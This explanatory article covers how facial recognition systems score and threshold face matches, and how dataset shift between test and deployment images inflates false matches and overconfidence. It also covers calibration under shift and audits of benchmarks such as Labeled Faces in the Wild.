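# Dataset Shift in Facial Recognition and Overconfidence in Matches

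## How facial recognition compares faces and how its errors are counted

POST, the UK Parliament's science office, defines facial recognition in a 2026 briefing as software that estimates how alike two faces are. The software produces a degree of similarity, which a rule or a person then uses to decide whether the faces belong to the same person. People unlock phones with it, border agencies check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to identify people in photographs.

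Developers build a facial recognition system using one collection of face images and test it on another, and customers then run it on a third. Dataset shift, also called domain shift, is a difference between the statistical distribution of the images used to build or test the system and that of the images it processes in use. Under dataset shift, the error rate measured in testing may be badly wrong in use, leading anyone who relies on it to trust matches too readily.

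### From photograph to score

A still from a surveillance camera might contain about two million pixel values. A detector finds the face and marks five landmarks on it, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then aligns the picture by rotating, scaling and cropping it so that the landmarks fall in standard positions. This leaves a square of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in all. A neural network converts the square into a list of 512 numbers, called the embedding. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (Nina da Hora, 2026) follows one photograph through these stages to the single score at the end.

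Developers train the network on photographs labelled by person, adjusting it until images of the same person give embeddings that are close together and images of different people give embeddings that are further apart. ArcFace, a widely used training method, enforces an angular margin between different people's clusters. Developers don't specify which facial features the network should use, so what the 512 numbers capture depends on the training photographs. The network returns 512 numbers for any square image it receives, so unless a quality check rejects the image first, a face 30 pixels wide that has been enlarged to fill the square gets an embedding just as a studio portrait does.

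To compare two embeddings $x$ and $y$, most research systems compute their cosine similarity:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides out the embeddings' lengths, so the score depends only on the angle between them and runs from −1 to 1. For example, the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a score of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a score of 0.

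In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold and reports a match if the score is at or above it. The owner of the system sets the threshold, and there is no standard value. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for camera surveillance, and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in crowds, both use ArcFace embeddings of 512 numbers and cosine similarity, but the first has a threshold of 0.35 and the second 0.72. Commercial scores vary even more widely. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of the technology, gives two recent algorithms' scores for a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One score is 6803.72 and the other is 0.4118, and both are strong matches. In an earlier set of slides, *State of the Art in Biometrics*,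 Grother, Ngan and Watson warn that scores are neither probabilities nor "percentage matches"; a score alone does not show how often two strangers would score as high.

### Verification and search

Verification checks a claimed identity by comparing two images. At a passport gate, for example, the software compares a live picture of the traveller with the passport photograph and decides whether they show the same person.

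A search compares one image, the probe, with every image in a gallery of stored reference pictures, and ranks the gallery by score. The operator can usually set how many top candidates come back and the minimum score a candidate needs to be included. A search with no minimum score returns candidates even when the person isn't in the gallery, while one with a high minimum may return none.

A search with a threshold returns only the candidates whose scores reach it, and often there are none. In live facial recognition, for example, cameras in a street compare passers-by against a watchlist, and officers nearby get an alert if someone's score reaches the threshold. An investigative search has no threshold and returns a ranked candidate list of fixed length, whatever the scores. Grother illustrates the difference with a list of eight candidates whose scores fall from 3.142 to 0.016. A threshold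 of 3.0 would return only the top candidate, while an investigator searching without one would see all eight.

If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, the investigative search still returns eight people, all of them wrong. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that situation at 100%, before any human review. The top candidate is the most similar face in the gallery, but its rank does not show whether it is similar enough to be a match.

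British police use both tools. According to POST, their retrospective searches compare probe images from CCTV, mobile phones and social media with the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records. The system lists the most similar images and an operator checks them. Some forces also let officers photograph a person in the street and search immediately from a mobile app.

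### Four error rates

Testers know who is in each picture, so they can label every comparison or search as mated or non-mated. A comparison is mated if both pictures show the same person, and a search is mated if the person searched for is in the database. The four rates below are based on these labels and illustrated with invented counts.

| Rate | What testers count | Invented count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
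| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons of different people that score at or above the threshold | 100 of 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Comparisons of the same person that score below the threshold | 40 of 2,000 | 2% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for someone absent from the gallery that still return a candidate at or above the threshold | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
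| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Searches for someone in the gallery that return that person | 460 of 500 | 92% |

FMR and FNMR describe single comparisons, while FPIR and TPIR describe whole searches. NIST usually reports the share of searches that miss (8% in the table), which is 1 minus TPIR, as the false negative identification rate.

Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, write the first two rates as areas under curves. Let $p_i(s)$ be the distribution of scores for non-mated comparisons, $p_g(s)$ that for mated ones, and $\tau$ the threshold. Then

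$$\mathrm{FMR}(\tau)=\int_{\tau}^{1}p_i(s)\,ds,\qquad \mathrm{FNMR}(\tau)=\int_{-1}^{\tau}p_g(s)\,ds.$$

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate (FNMR). Neither rate is informative alone, so testers fix one and report the other. Dai and colleagues note that academic results mostly give FNMR at an FMR of one in ten thousand, that NIST's visa and border tests use one in a million, and that searches of large galleries may need one in a hundred million or lower. For searches, NIST compares misses with the false positive identification rate (FPIR) held at three in a thousand, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*.

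### What "99.9% accurate" leaves out

A facial recognition algorithm's error rate depends on the threshold, the gallery size and the images used. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) shows the effect of changing the threshold while keeping the algorithm and test images the same. Testers at the laboratory, which is the UK's national measurement institute, searched photographs of 401 volunteers against a gallery with about 180,000 police custody pictures. At a threshold of 3500, all 3,513 mated searches (those where the person was in the gallery) ranked the right person first, and no non-mated search returned anyone. At 2010, one non-mated search in twenty returned a false candidate. At 7727, one mated search in twenty failed to return the right person.

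Gallery size matters because every stored face is another chance of a false match. If comparisons are independent and one FMR holds for everybody, a non-mated search of $N$ faces has

$$\mathrm{FPIR}=1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^{N},$$

which is close to $N\times\mathrm{FMR}$ while that product is small. Grother's example is a casino with a gallery of 500 known cheats and an FMR of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors produce about five false alarms a day. Now take a system that is "99.9% accurate" in the sense that it correctly rejects 999 of every 1,000 pairs of strangers. Against a gallery of 1,000 people, the formula gives a false match in 63% of non-mated searches. There is an exception: some search algorithms keep FPIR roughly constant as the gallery grows, which is one reason to measure a search directly instead of calculating from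 single comparisons.

*Drishti AI-Event Guardian* illustrates how much a small test can differ from a large search. Its developers chose the threshold of 0.72 using 200 pairs of images. At that threshold, 93% of the reported matches were correct and the system found 81% of the same-person pairs. If half of the pairs showed different people, about six of those 100 pairs were falsely matched, an FMR of about 6%. The system is designed for galleries of up to 50,000 faces. At that rate, searching a full gallery for one missing person would produce about 3,000 false matches. The true number may be much lower, particularly if the developers picked difficult pairs, but 200 pairs are far too few to establish that.

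The third condition is image quality. The National Physical Laboratory obtained its perfect result using in-focus photographs of volunteers, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory cautions that probe images in retrospective police searches vary in quality, which can change the scores and may call for a different threshold.

Even with all three conditions stated, a percentage can mislead if its denominator is missing. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were true, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003%. Yet the ten false alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts. The 0.0003% rate implies a denominator of about three million, which is consistent with the number of faces scanned. That rate describes a passer-by's risk of triggering a false alert, while the 0.5% tells an officer who has just received an alert how likely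 it is to be false.

Grother and colleagues suggest asking anyone who claims 99.5% accuracy what the figure measures. If it is the share of searches that put the right person at the top of the list, the next question is how big the database was. If it is the share of true matches accepted, the next question is what the false accept rate was. One should also ask whose photographs were used.

### Training, evaluation and deployment data

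Training data, the images a model learns from, come largely from the web. Dai and colleagues describe collections that researchers scraped and sorted by the name of the celebrity each image supposedly shows. One of the largest, WebFace42M, has about 42 million images of two million identities. The labels can be poor, and roughly half of an older collection, MS-Celeb-1M, is noise. Public figures also get photographed often, and mostly in decent light.

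Evaluation data are the images on which testers measure accuracy. Academic benchmarks consist mostly of web photographs. Government tests use official pictures such as mugshots, visa photographs and border-crossing images, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) also included webcam pictures, frames from surveillance video and "wild" photographs taken without controls. The most prominent accuracy figures tend to come from the higher-quality images. NIST attributed the low error rates in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative subjects, and expected accuracy to decline in other circumstances.

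In deployment, the algorithm compares whatever image the user submits with whatever images the gallery holds. In police work the probe may be a camera still, a phone picture or a screenshot from social media. The subject did not pose, and may be looking down, half hidden or far from the lens. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the limits of pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur and occlusion within which an algorithm can be expected to work. A passport office can reject a photograph that falls outside those limits, but a detective investigating a robbery may have only one blurred frame to submit.

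Grother and colleagues explain why it is hard to test facial recognition on deployment data. Tests on stored images are cheap, large and repeatable, but they leave out the camera and the human reviewer. Trials with volunteers in a mock-up include both, but have a few hundred subjects at most. A test of the live system measures performance in actual use, but the testers do not know who the impostors are and may never find out. For these reasons, most published error rates come from stored images, and someone has to judge how well they apply to live use.

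### Who is overconfident

Overconfidence here means trusting a match, or a system's accuracy, more than the error rate on the data in use justifies. It can come from the product's display, the buyer's decision or the operator's reading of a single result.

Facial recognition systems often display similarity scores as confidence scores. The *City Sentinel* dashboard shows "match confidence scores" over live camera feeds, but the system matches faces by cosine similarity, with a cut-off tuned by experiment. The word "confidence" can lead viewers to read the number as the probability that the match is correct.

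Buyers often see test results through a vendor's announcement. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised first place in all of NIST's mugshot searches, one of them against a gallery of 12 million identities, as "exceptional accuracy at a national scale". The ranking is useful to an agency that will search with mugshots, but it does not measure which algorithm is best for searching with doorbell-camera footage.

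An operator can't use an average error rate to determine whether a particular candidate matches a particular probe. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, searches often rank the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human has to decide. An operator who knows only that the system did well in tests may treat the top-ranked candidate as a confirmed match.

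These errors can occur separately. A buyer may understand a test perfectly and still give operators a screen that misleads them, and a careful operator may work with a threshold that someone else set using the wrong images. The evidence therefore has to cover both how much error rates change when the images in use differ from those in the test, and whether the people who choose these systems and act on their matches adjust their confidence accordingly.

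## What changed data do to error rates and to the meaning of a match

When a facial recognition system moves from testing to real-world use, its error rates can change. Even if they stay the same, a match can become less likely to be correct. Probability theory separates these two problems and shows which changes a user can correct with arithmetic and which require a new test. Finding out how far real scores shift requires measurement.

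### Three kinds of shift

Machine learning researchers used to have a different name for nearly every version of dataset shift. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) listed six of these names, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", and proposed a single set of definitions. They compared a classifier's training data with the data it processes in use, but the definitions work just as well for differences between evaluation and deployment data.

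Let $x$ be what the system observes and $y$ the class it has to work out. In facial recognition, $x$ is a pair of images and $y$ is whether the pair is mated or non-mated. Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ in the test and their joint distribution in use. That joint distribution can be split in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

The kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

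In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ does not. The system receives a different mix of inputs, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Blurred probes are the usual example. Suppose one probe in a hundred was blurred in the test and half are blurred in use. If blur is equally common among mated and non-mated pairs, any given pair of images, blurred or sharp, is as likely to show the same person as it was in the test.

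In prior probability shift, also called label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose half the searches in a test were mated, and a police force then uses the system on a series of thefts by people with no criminal record. Far fewer of its searches will be mated, so a larger share of the candidates will be wrong, even though the photographs look no different from those in the test.

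Concept shift is a change in the relationship between $x$ and $y$, as when a face ages after enrolment. Two pictures of one person taken ten years apart look less alike than two taken in the same month, so after ten years a moderate resemblance is weaker evidence against a match. The effect is largest for people enrolled as children. Grother reports that one 2024 algorithm, searching a gallery of 1.6 million people, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery photos were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Recognition works best for people between 30 and 60, whose appearance changes more slowly.

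These examples follow common usage, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues define the terms more strictly. They distinguish problems in which the features cause the class from problems in which the class causes the features. In card fraud, the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms. Under their definitions, covariate shift can occur only in the first kind of problem and prior probability shift only in the second.

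Facial recognition resembles diagnosis because a person's identity helps determine what the photograph looks like. Blurred probes are therefore, strictly speaking, concept shift, because they change $P(x\mid y)$. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered concept shift the hardest of the three kinds, and considered the problem impossible to solve when $P(x\mid y)$ and $P(y)$ change together. A police force with poor cameras and an incomplete gallery can expect both to change.

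The disagreement about blur depends largely on what counts as $x$. A careful examiner who has both images can see blur and allow for it, but a score of 0.6 does not show whether the probe was sharp. If blur lowers the scores of same-person pairs, then 0.6 is different evidence for a sharp probe than for a blurred one, and its overall meaning changes with the proportion of blurred probes. Blur is therefore concept shift under either definition for anyone who works from the score alone.

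The remedy depends on the type of shift. If only the prior has changed, the error rates from the test still hold, and the user needs only to reconsider how likely a match is to be correct. If the images of mated or non-mated pairs have changed, the error rates need to be measured again.

Researchers can't tell from the data which kind of shift has occurred unless they know the true classes. Tasche (2023) explains that many different joint distributions of features and classes produce the same distribution of features. Researchers therefore add an assumption, often a causal one, and typically settle on either prior probability shift or covariate shift. If a police force's top scores decline over a year, fewer of its suspects may be in the gallery, or its probe images may have got worse. The force can't tell which until it establishes the true identities of the people in a sample of its probes.

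### Why small changes in the tail matter

The false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) are areas under the non-mated and mated score densities, $p_i$ and $p_g$. To set a threshold, testers work backwards from a target FMR, $\alpha$:

$$\tau(\alpha)=\min\{\tau:\mathrm{FMR}(\tau)\le\alpha\}.$$

To set the threshold, evaluators sort the non-mated scores, which come from pairs of different people, from highest to lowest and count down to the target false match rate. With ten million scores and a target of one in a million, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The other scores could change without moving it, as long as the nine above it stayed above and the rest stayed below. The threshold is thus an extreme quantile of the non-mated distribution, and it depends on the few pairs of different people that the algorithm scores as most similar.

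In a simplified model, both densities are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for non-mated pairs and on 7.75 for mated pairs. A threshold of 4.75 then gives an FMR of about one in a million. The table shows the effect of moving the curves while keeping that threshold.

| Change in the scores | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.13% |
| Non-mated scores rise by 0.5 | 1 in 95,000 | 0.13% |
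| Mated scores fall by 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3% |
| Non-mated scores rise by 0.5, mated scores fall by 1 | 1 in 95,000 | 2.3% |
| Non-mated scores fall by 0.5, mated scores fall by 1 | 1 in 13,000,000 | 2.3% |

When the threshold is set for a very low false match rate (FMR), a rise of half a standard deviation in the non-mated scores can multiply the FMR by more than ten. At a threshold set for an FMR of 1%, the same rise multiplies it by only 3.4. A given shift multiplies the FMR more when the target is lower, which matters for large searches because they need a very low FMR.

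The tenfold rise in FMR barely changes average accuracy. On a benchmark with equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, it lowers accuracy by about 0.0005 percentage points. A developer who reports accuracy to one decimal place would publish the same figure before and after.

In the model, a shift can also increase false matches, missed matches or both. Grother reports that both errors rise as a head turns away from the camera. The effect of poor resolution is less predictable. Grother gives an example in which an image of 32 by 24 pixels gets a high score against a picture of someone else. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) reports that blur or low resolution in the probe can significantly raise the false positive identification rate (FPIR). But in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*,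 Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) found that a system using a threshold fixed on good images missed nearly every enrolled person and returned almost no false matches when the probes were badly degraded. That resembles the last row of the table. A buyer therefore can't assume that poor images make false matches less likely.

Real score distributions can contain more high scores than a bell curve would predict. Dai and colleagues compared non-mated scores for people whose photographs were in a network's training data with scores for people whose photographs were not. The medians were 0.0005 and 0.0010, and the 99.9th percentiles were 0.1490 and 0.1500. But the score that one non-mated pair in a million exceeds was 0.3055 for the people in the training data and 0.5265 for the others, a difference that could not have been predicted from the lowest 99.9% of scores. A bell curve that fitted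 the 99.9th percentile would have put that score at about 0.23 for both groups.

Testers therefore need a great many comparisons to locate the threshold, and they have fewer independent ones than the totals suggest. IJB-C, a widely used benchmark, has about 15.6 million official non-mated comparisons, but they involve only 3,531 people. Each person appears in many comparisons, so someone with a common sort of face may cause several false matches. Dai and colleagues estimate that, at an FMR of one in a million, the benchmark is equivalent to only 2.7 million independent comparisons. It should therefore yield about three independent false matches, while the usual rules of thumb require at least 10 or 30. A threshold set from so few false matches is uncertain even before the data change.

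### Searching a larger or different gallery

A non-mated search produces no false match only if all $N$ comparisons fall below the threshold, which has probability $(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N$ if the comparisons are independent. This gives the gallery formula, $\mathrm{FPIR}=1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N$. With an FMR of one in a million, the FPIR is about 16% for a gallery of 180,000 images and 63% for a gallery of one million. If the FMR rises tenfold, as it did in the bell-curve example, the FPIR for 180,000 images rises to about 83%. A shift too small to affect the published accuracy can thus cause most searches for people who aren't in the gallery to return a false match, when previously most returned none.

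NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* reports that most algorithms search by making $N$ separate comparisons, as the formula requires, but a significant minority don't. The algorithms that keep FPIR constant as the gallery grows do so by adjusting the highest non-mated scores.

Independence is also doubtful when an algorithm does make separate comparisons, because all $N$ of them share one probe. Suppose the FMR averages one in a million, but a tenth of the probes account for all the false matches, perhaps because they are blurred. For those probes the FMR is one in 100,000. In a gallery of 180,000, they have an FPIR of 83% and the rest have an FPIR of zero. The average is about 8%, half of what the formula gives, but the formula badly understates the risk for the blurred probes. An operator who knows only the average cannot tell which risk applies to a given search.

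The FMR also varies between groups of people. Grother lists higher rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young, with large differences between algorithms. NIST therefore extends the formula to a mixed gallery. If $n_j$ is the number of people from group $j$ in the gallery and $\mathrm{FMR}_{ij}$ is the false match rate between groups $i$ and $j$, a non-mated search for someone from group $i$ has

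$$\mathrm{FPIR}_i=1-\prod_j(1-\mathrm{FMR}_{ij})^{n_j}\approx\sum_j \mathrm{FMR}_{ij}\,n_j,$$

where the approximation holds while the expected number of false matches per search is small.

Grother gives the example of a gallery of 100,000 people in two groups, with no false matches between the groups. The 20,000 people in group A have an FMR of one in 100,000, and the 80,000 in group B have an FMR of one in ten million. The exact formula gives an FPIR of about 18% for group A (the approximation Grother uses gives 20%) and 0.8% for group B. A thousand non-mated searches for each group would together produce about 189 false positives, nearly all in group A.

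Now suppose group A is people over 65, group B is younger adults, and the gallery's mix of ages reverses to 80,000 of A and 20,000 of B. The FPIR becomes about 55% for the older group and 0.2% for the younger one. The same 2,000 searches produce about 553 false positives, nearly three times as many, although the algorithm, the threshold and the size of the gallery have not changed. Real searches are more complicated because members of different groups also falsely match each other. NIST notes significant false match rates between males and females aged 12 to 20, for example. The number of false positives for a group also depends on how often the police search for its members.

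A new mix of ages is concept shift in the strict sense, because it changes the non-mated density over all pairs, but the density within each combination of age groups stays the same. A buyer therefore needs the FMR for every combination, not just an overall FMR, to recalculate the FPIR for a new gallery with the formula above.

Which type of dataset shift a larger gallery represents depends on whether one counts comparisons or searches. In a gallery with one picture per person, a mated search includes exactly one mated comparison, whatever the gallery's size. If one counts comparisons, growing the gallery from 1,000 people to a million is prior probability shift, because the mated share falls from one in a thousand to one in a million while the scores for mated and non-mated pairs keep the same distributions.

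For the search as a whole, the top score matters, and its distribution does change as the gallery grows. Under the independence assumption, the median of the highest non-mated score is the threshold at which $(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N=\tfrac12$, or $\mathrm{FMR}\approx 0.69/N$. The best lookalike in a gallery of 1,000 therefore typically has a score that about 7 in 10,000 pairs of strangers reach, compared with about 7 in ten million for a gallery of a million. For someone looking at the top candidate, this is concept shift, because a search for a person who isn't in the gallery returns a better lookalike when the gallery is larger.

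Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, review earlier experiments in which larger galleries raised non-mated scores and left mated scores largely unchanged. In one set of tests, with galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of gallery size. Accuracy depends most on how many people in the gallery belong to the probe's own demographic group. Doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate and has no noticeable effect on searches for women.

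A larger gallery is more likely to contain the person being searched for, but also more likely to contain a lookalike. Whether a returned candidate becomes more or less trustworthy depends on which of these chances has more effect. An agency that adds millions of driving-licence photographs to a gallery of mugshots increases both.

### What a match is worth

Similarity scores have no standard scale. A developer could square every positive score, or multiply all scores by a thousand, without changing the order of the candidates or, once the threshold was converted, the error rates. A score therefore cannot by itself be the probability of a match. That probability also depends on how likely the person was to be in the gallery before the search, and an algorithm that compares two images does not have that information.

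A score can be converted into an FMR, the share of pairs of different people that score at least as high. The two recent algorithms in Grother's John Lennon example gave scores that fewer than one such pair in two million would reach. But the FMR is not the probability that the match is wrong. Grother and colleagues also show two recent algorithms falsely matching a pair of siblings, again with scores that fewer than one pair in two million would reach. The FMR describes the pairs of different people in the test, and few of those pairs are siblings.

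To get from a score to a probability one needs Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{mated}\mid s)}{P(\text{non-mated}\mid s)}=\frac{p_g(s)}{p_i(s)}\times\frac{P(\text{mated})}{P(\text{non-mated})}.$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds of a match before anyone looks at the score. The fraction $p_g(s)/p_i(s)$ is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if the images show the same person than if they show different people. A likelihood ratio of 100 turns even odds into odds of 100 to 1, a probability of 99%. It turns prior odds of 1 to 1,000 into odds of 1 to 10, a probability of 9%.

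The same rule applies to a whole search, with the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the FPIR in place of the densities. Published tests of police systems provide two operating points as examples. The strict one has a TPIR of 99.0% and an FPIR of 2.7%, so the likelihood ratio for a returned result is 99.0/2.7, or about 37. The loose one has a TPIR of 99.8% and an FPIR of 32.6%, so the ratio is about 3. The table applies each operating point to 10,000 searches.

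| Share of people sought who are in the gallery | Operating point | Results that include the right person | Results from non-mated searches | Share of results that include the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Strict | 4,950 | 135 | 97% |
| Half | Loose | 4,990 | 1,630 | 75% |
| A tenth | Strict | 990 | 243 | 80% |
| A tenth | Loose | 998 | 2,934 | 25% |

The loose point has a slightly higher TPIR than the strict point. When half the people are in the gallery, it finds 40 more of them but also returns 1,495 more results for people who aren't there. When a tenth are in the gallery, it finds eight more people but returns 2,691 more false results. The chance that a result an officer gets at the loose point includes the right person is then one in four.

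Prior probability shift accounts for the difference between the rows where half the people are in the gallery and the rows where a tenth are. The TPIR and FPIR are the same in both, so the officer could not have learned of the difference from even a perfectly accurate test report. If the non-mated scores also change and the FMR rises tenfold, the FPIR at the strict point rises from 2.7% to about 24%, according to the gallery formula. The share of results that include the right person then drops from 97% to about 81% if half the people are in the gallery, and from 80% to about 31% if a tenth are.

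The calculation assumes that the TPIR and FPIR are the same for every probe, though both vary with image quality and between groups of people. It leaves out mated searches that miss the right person and return somebody else, which would be fewer than one in a thousand at either point if the two errors are independent. It also doesn't account for results that include other people as well as the right person. At the loose point, perhaps a third of the successful searches would return such results, leaving an operator to choose between the candidates.

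The biggest difficulty is estimating the prior. Pangelinan and colleagues point out that an investigator working from surveillance footage cannot know in advance whether the person is in the gallery. A police force could use old cases with known outcomes to estimate how often the person is in the gallery for a type of crime, but the person was probably more likely to be in the gallery in cases that were solved. Other evidence in the case also changes the prior. A facial recognition product therefore cannot display a well-founded probability of a match unless someone supplies a prior. It could display a likelihood ratio if the developer had measured both densities on images like the ones in use.

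### Calibration on one set of images and use on another

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with how often it is right, so nine in ten of the matches it labels 90% should be correct. To calibrate a face matcher, a developer can collect image pairs with known answers, record what fraction of pairs at each score show the same person, and fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. Developers also use "threshold calibration" to mean choosing a score threshold to reach a target error rate. The result of either procedure depends on the images the developer uses.

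According to Bayes' rule, the fitted curve combines the mated density, the non-mated density and the prior, so a change in any of them makes the curve wrong. For example, with the bell curves from the earlier table, the likelihood ratio at a score of 4.75 is about 900. If the calibration set has one mated pair for every 1,000 non-mated pairs, the correct probability at that score is about 47%. A well-fitted curve will continue to give 47% even if the densities or the prior later change.

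If the non-mated scores then rise by 0.5, the likelihood ratio at 4.75 falls to about 94 and the true probability to 9%, but the system still displays 47%, which is overconfident by a factor of five. If instead the mated scores fall by 1, a score of 4.75 becomes much more typical of mated pairs. The likelihood ratio rises to nearly 11,000 and the true probability to about 92%, so the system is underconfident at that score, even though it misses more people than before. If neither distribution changes but mated pairs become ten times rarer, the true probability falls to about 8%. This last error is the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows the new prior can divide the odds by ten, while correcting the others requires new images with known answers.

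Researchers have tried to calibrate the top score of a face search by modelling the tail of the score distribution with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Pangelinan and colleagues cite a test on web photographs in which this worked better than a threshold on the scores, but they note that such methods rely on assumptions about the distribution that may fail in deployment. Refitting the model for every combination of image quality and gallery would help, but it would require knowing in which searches the person is actually in the gallery, which is what the investigator is trying to find out.

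The best recent evidence on calibration under shift comes from images other than faces. Ovadia and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2019, and many later studies tested remedies on artificially corrupted images. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied natural shifts, such as a new mammography scanner, a different staining protocol for tissue samples, or wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 models on eight classification tasks and compared ways of calibrating them.

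Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. The developer chooses the constant that works best on a separate set of labelled images, called the calibration set. The scaling changes the network's stated confidence but not its choice of class. Roschewitz and colleagues found that newer methods designed for dataset shift did not necessarily do better than simple ones like this. They found that adding some unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the calibration set helped single models most, and that about one for every ten ordinary images worked well.

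Models with better calibration on shifted data tended to have worse calibration on the original data. Averaging the predictions of three models improved calibration on both kinds of data, as did starting from a large pretrained model. But for the averaged models, adding texture images often made calibration on shifted data worse. Developers can make calibration more robust, but the best method varies, and a good result on the original data does not guarantee a good one elsewhere.

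None of the eight tasks involved faces. The classifiers chose among fixed sets of 2 to 345 classes and produced a probability for each class, whereas a face search produces similarity scores and has to handle people who were in neither the training data nor the gallery. The study still gives good reason to distrust a face calibration that a developer fitted on other images, but it can't show how large the error would be. To measure it, a police force would need to search its own gallery with probe images from its own cameras, know reliably who was in each picture, and repeat the test when the cameras or the gallery changed.

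## What audits of benchmarks found

Researchers compare facial recognition algorithms on shared test sets, called benchmarks. An audit of a benchmark checks whose photographs it contains, whether the labels are right, whether the people in it also appear in the training data, and whether it has enough comparisons to measure the error rates that developers report.

### Labeled Faces in the Wild

Gary Huang and three colleagues released Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) in 2007 for research on face verification. It contains 13,233 photographs from the web, showing 5,749 named people. Only 1,680 people have more than one photograph, so the other 4,069 can appear only in non-mated pairs. The dataset includes only faces that a standard detector of the time could find, which excluded faces that were too hidden or turned.

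The main LFW test has 6,000 pairs, half mated and half non-mated. A single false match among the 3,000 non-mated pairs is a false match rate (FMR) of 0.03%, more than 300 times the one in a million that NIST uses for visa images. The non-mated pairs are also mostly easy, because they are random pairings of people who often differ in sex, age or ethnicity. Fine-grained LFW, a harder version, replaces them with 3,000 pairs of lookalikes chosen by crowd workers.

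The dataset's website, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, lists seven pairs in the main test that are labelled as the same person but show different people. The dataset's creators left the errors in so that new results would stay comparable with old ones. The errors matter now because the best scores are so high. Dai and colleagues measured 99.82% accuracy for a public ArcFace network, or about 11 mistakes in 6,000 pairs. If the network correctly rejected the seven mislabelled pairs, it made only about four real mistakes.

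LFW's creators warn, for several reasons, that no score on it, however high, shows that an algorithm is suitable for a commercial purpose. Verification results give little indication of how well an algorithm will search a gallery. LFW has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, and many ethnic groups are barely represented or missing. Poor lighting, extreme poses, heavy occlusion and low resolution are rare in it, although an algorithm for recognising people "in the wild" has to handle all of them. The collection is also too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

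*About Face*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Genevieve Fried (2021), surveyed more than 100 face datasets built between 1976 and 2019, with about 145 million images of 17 million people. The early datasets were small, and people posed for them. From the mid-1990s, US government agencies paid for larger ones as the technology began to look commercially useful. After LFW, researchers increasingly took pictures from the web without asking the people in them, and deep learning then created a demand for millions of images. Raji and Fried argue that a dataset is shaped by its builders' purposes and resources, which builders should disclose so that others can judge how the technology will work outside the laboratory.

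### People in both the training and the test data

Web collections rely heavily on public figures, so the same person can easily end up in both the training and the test data. Haiyu Wu and colleagues found that nearly half of the identities in the LFW benchmark were also in MS1MV2, a common training set. When they retrained networks with and without the shared people, the overlap raised accuracy by between 0.04 and 1.01 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. These gains are small, but six competing training methods differed by only 0.17 points in average accuracy on the same family of tests.

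Average accuracy does not show changes at a very low FMR, so Dai and colleagues measured how overlap affected the FNMR with the FMR held at one in ten thousand, one in a hundred thousand and one in a million. They first had to find the people who appeared in both the training and test sets. They audited the training set WebFace42M against test sets that included IJB-C, whose builders also found subjects through lists of celebrities.

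WebFace42M's developers had tried to remove people who were in IJB-C by deleting any training identity whose similarity to a test subject exceeded 0.7. The error rate of a fixed cut-off is unknown, because the highest score among two million strangers depends on the network and the number of faces searched. To base their cut-off on measured scores, Dai and colleagues took 4,000 faces from WebFace42M, searched for each among the other identities, and recorded the top score. Only one search in a thousand exceeded 0.5208, so they used that as the cut-off. They then searched WebFace42M for each IJB-C subject, using up to eight photographs, and flagged the subject if any photograph scored above the cut-off. They used a network trained on a different collection, since a network gives unusually high scores to people it was trained on.

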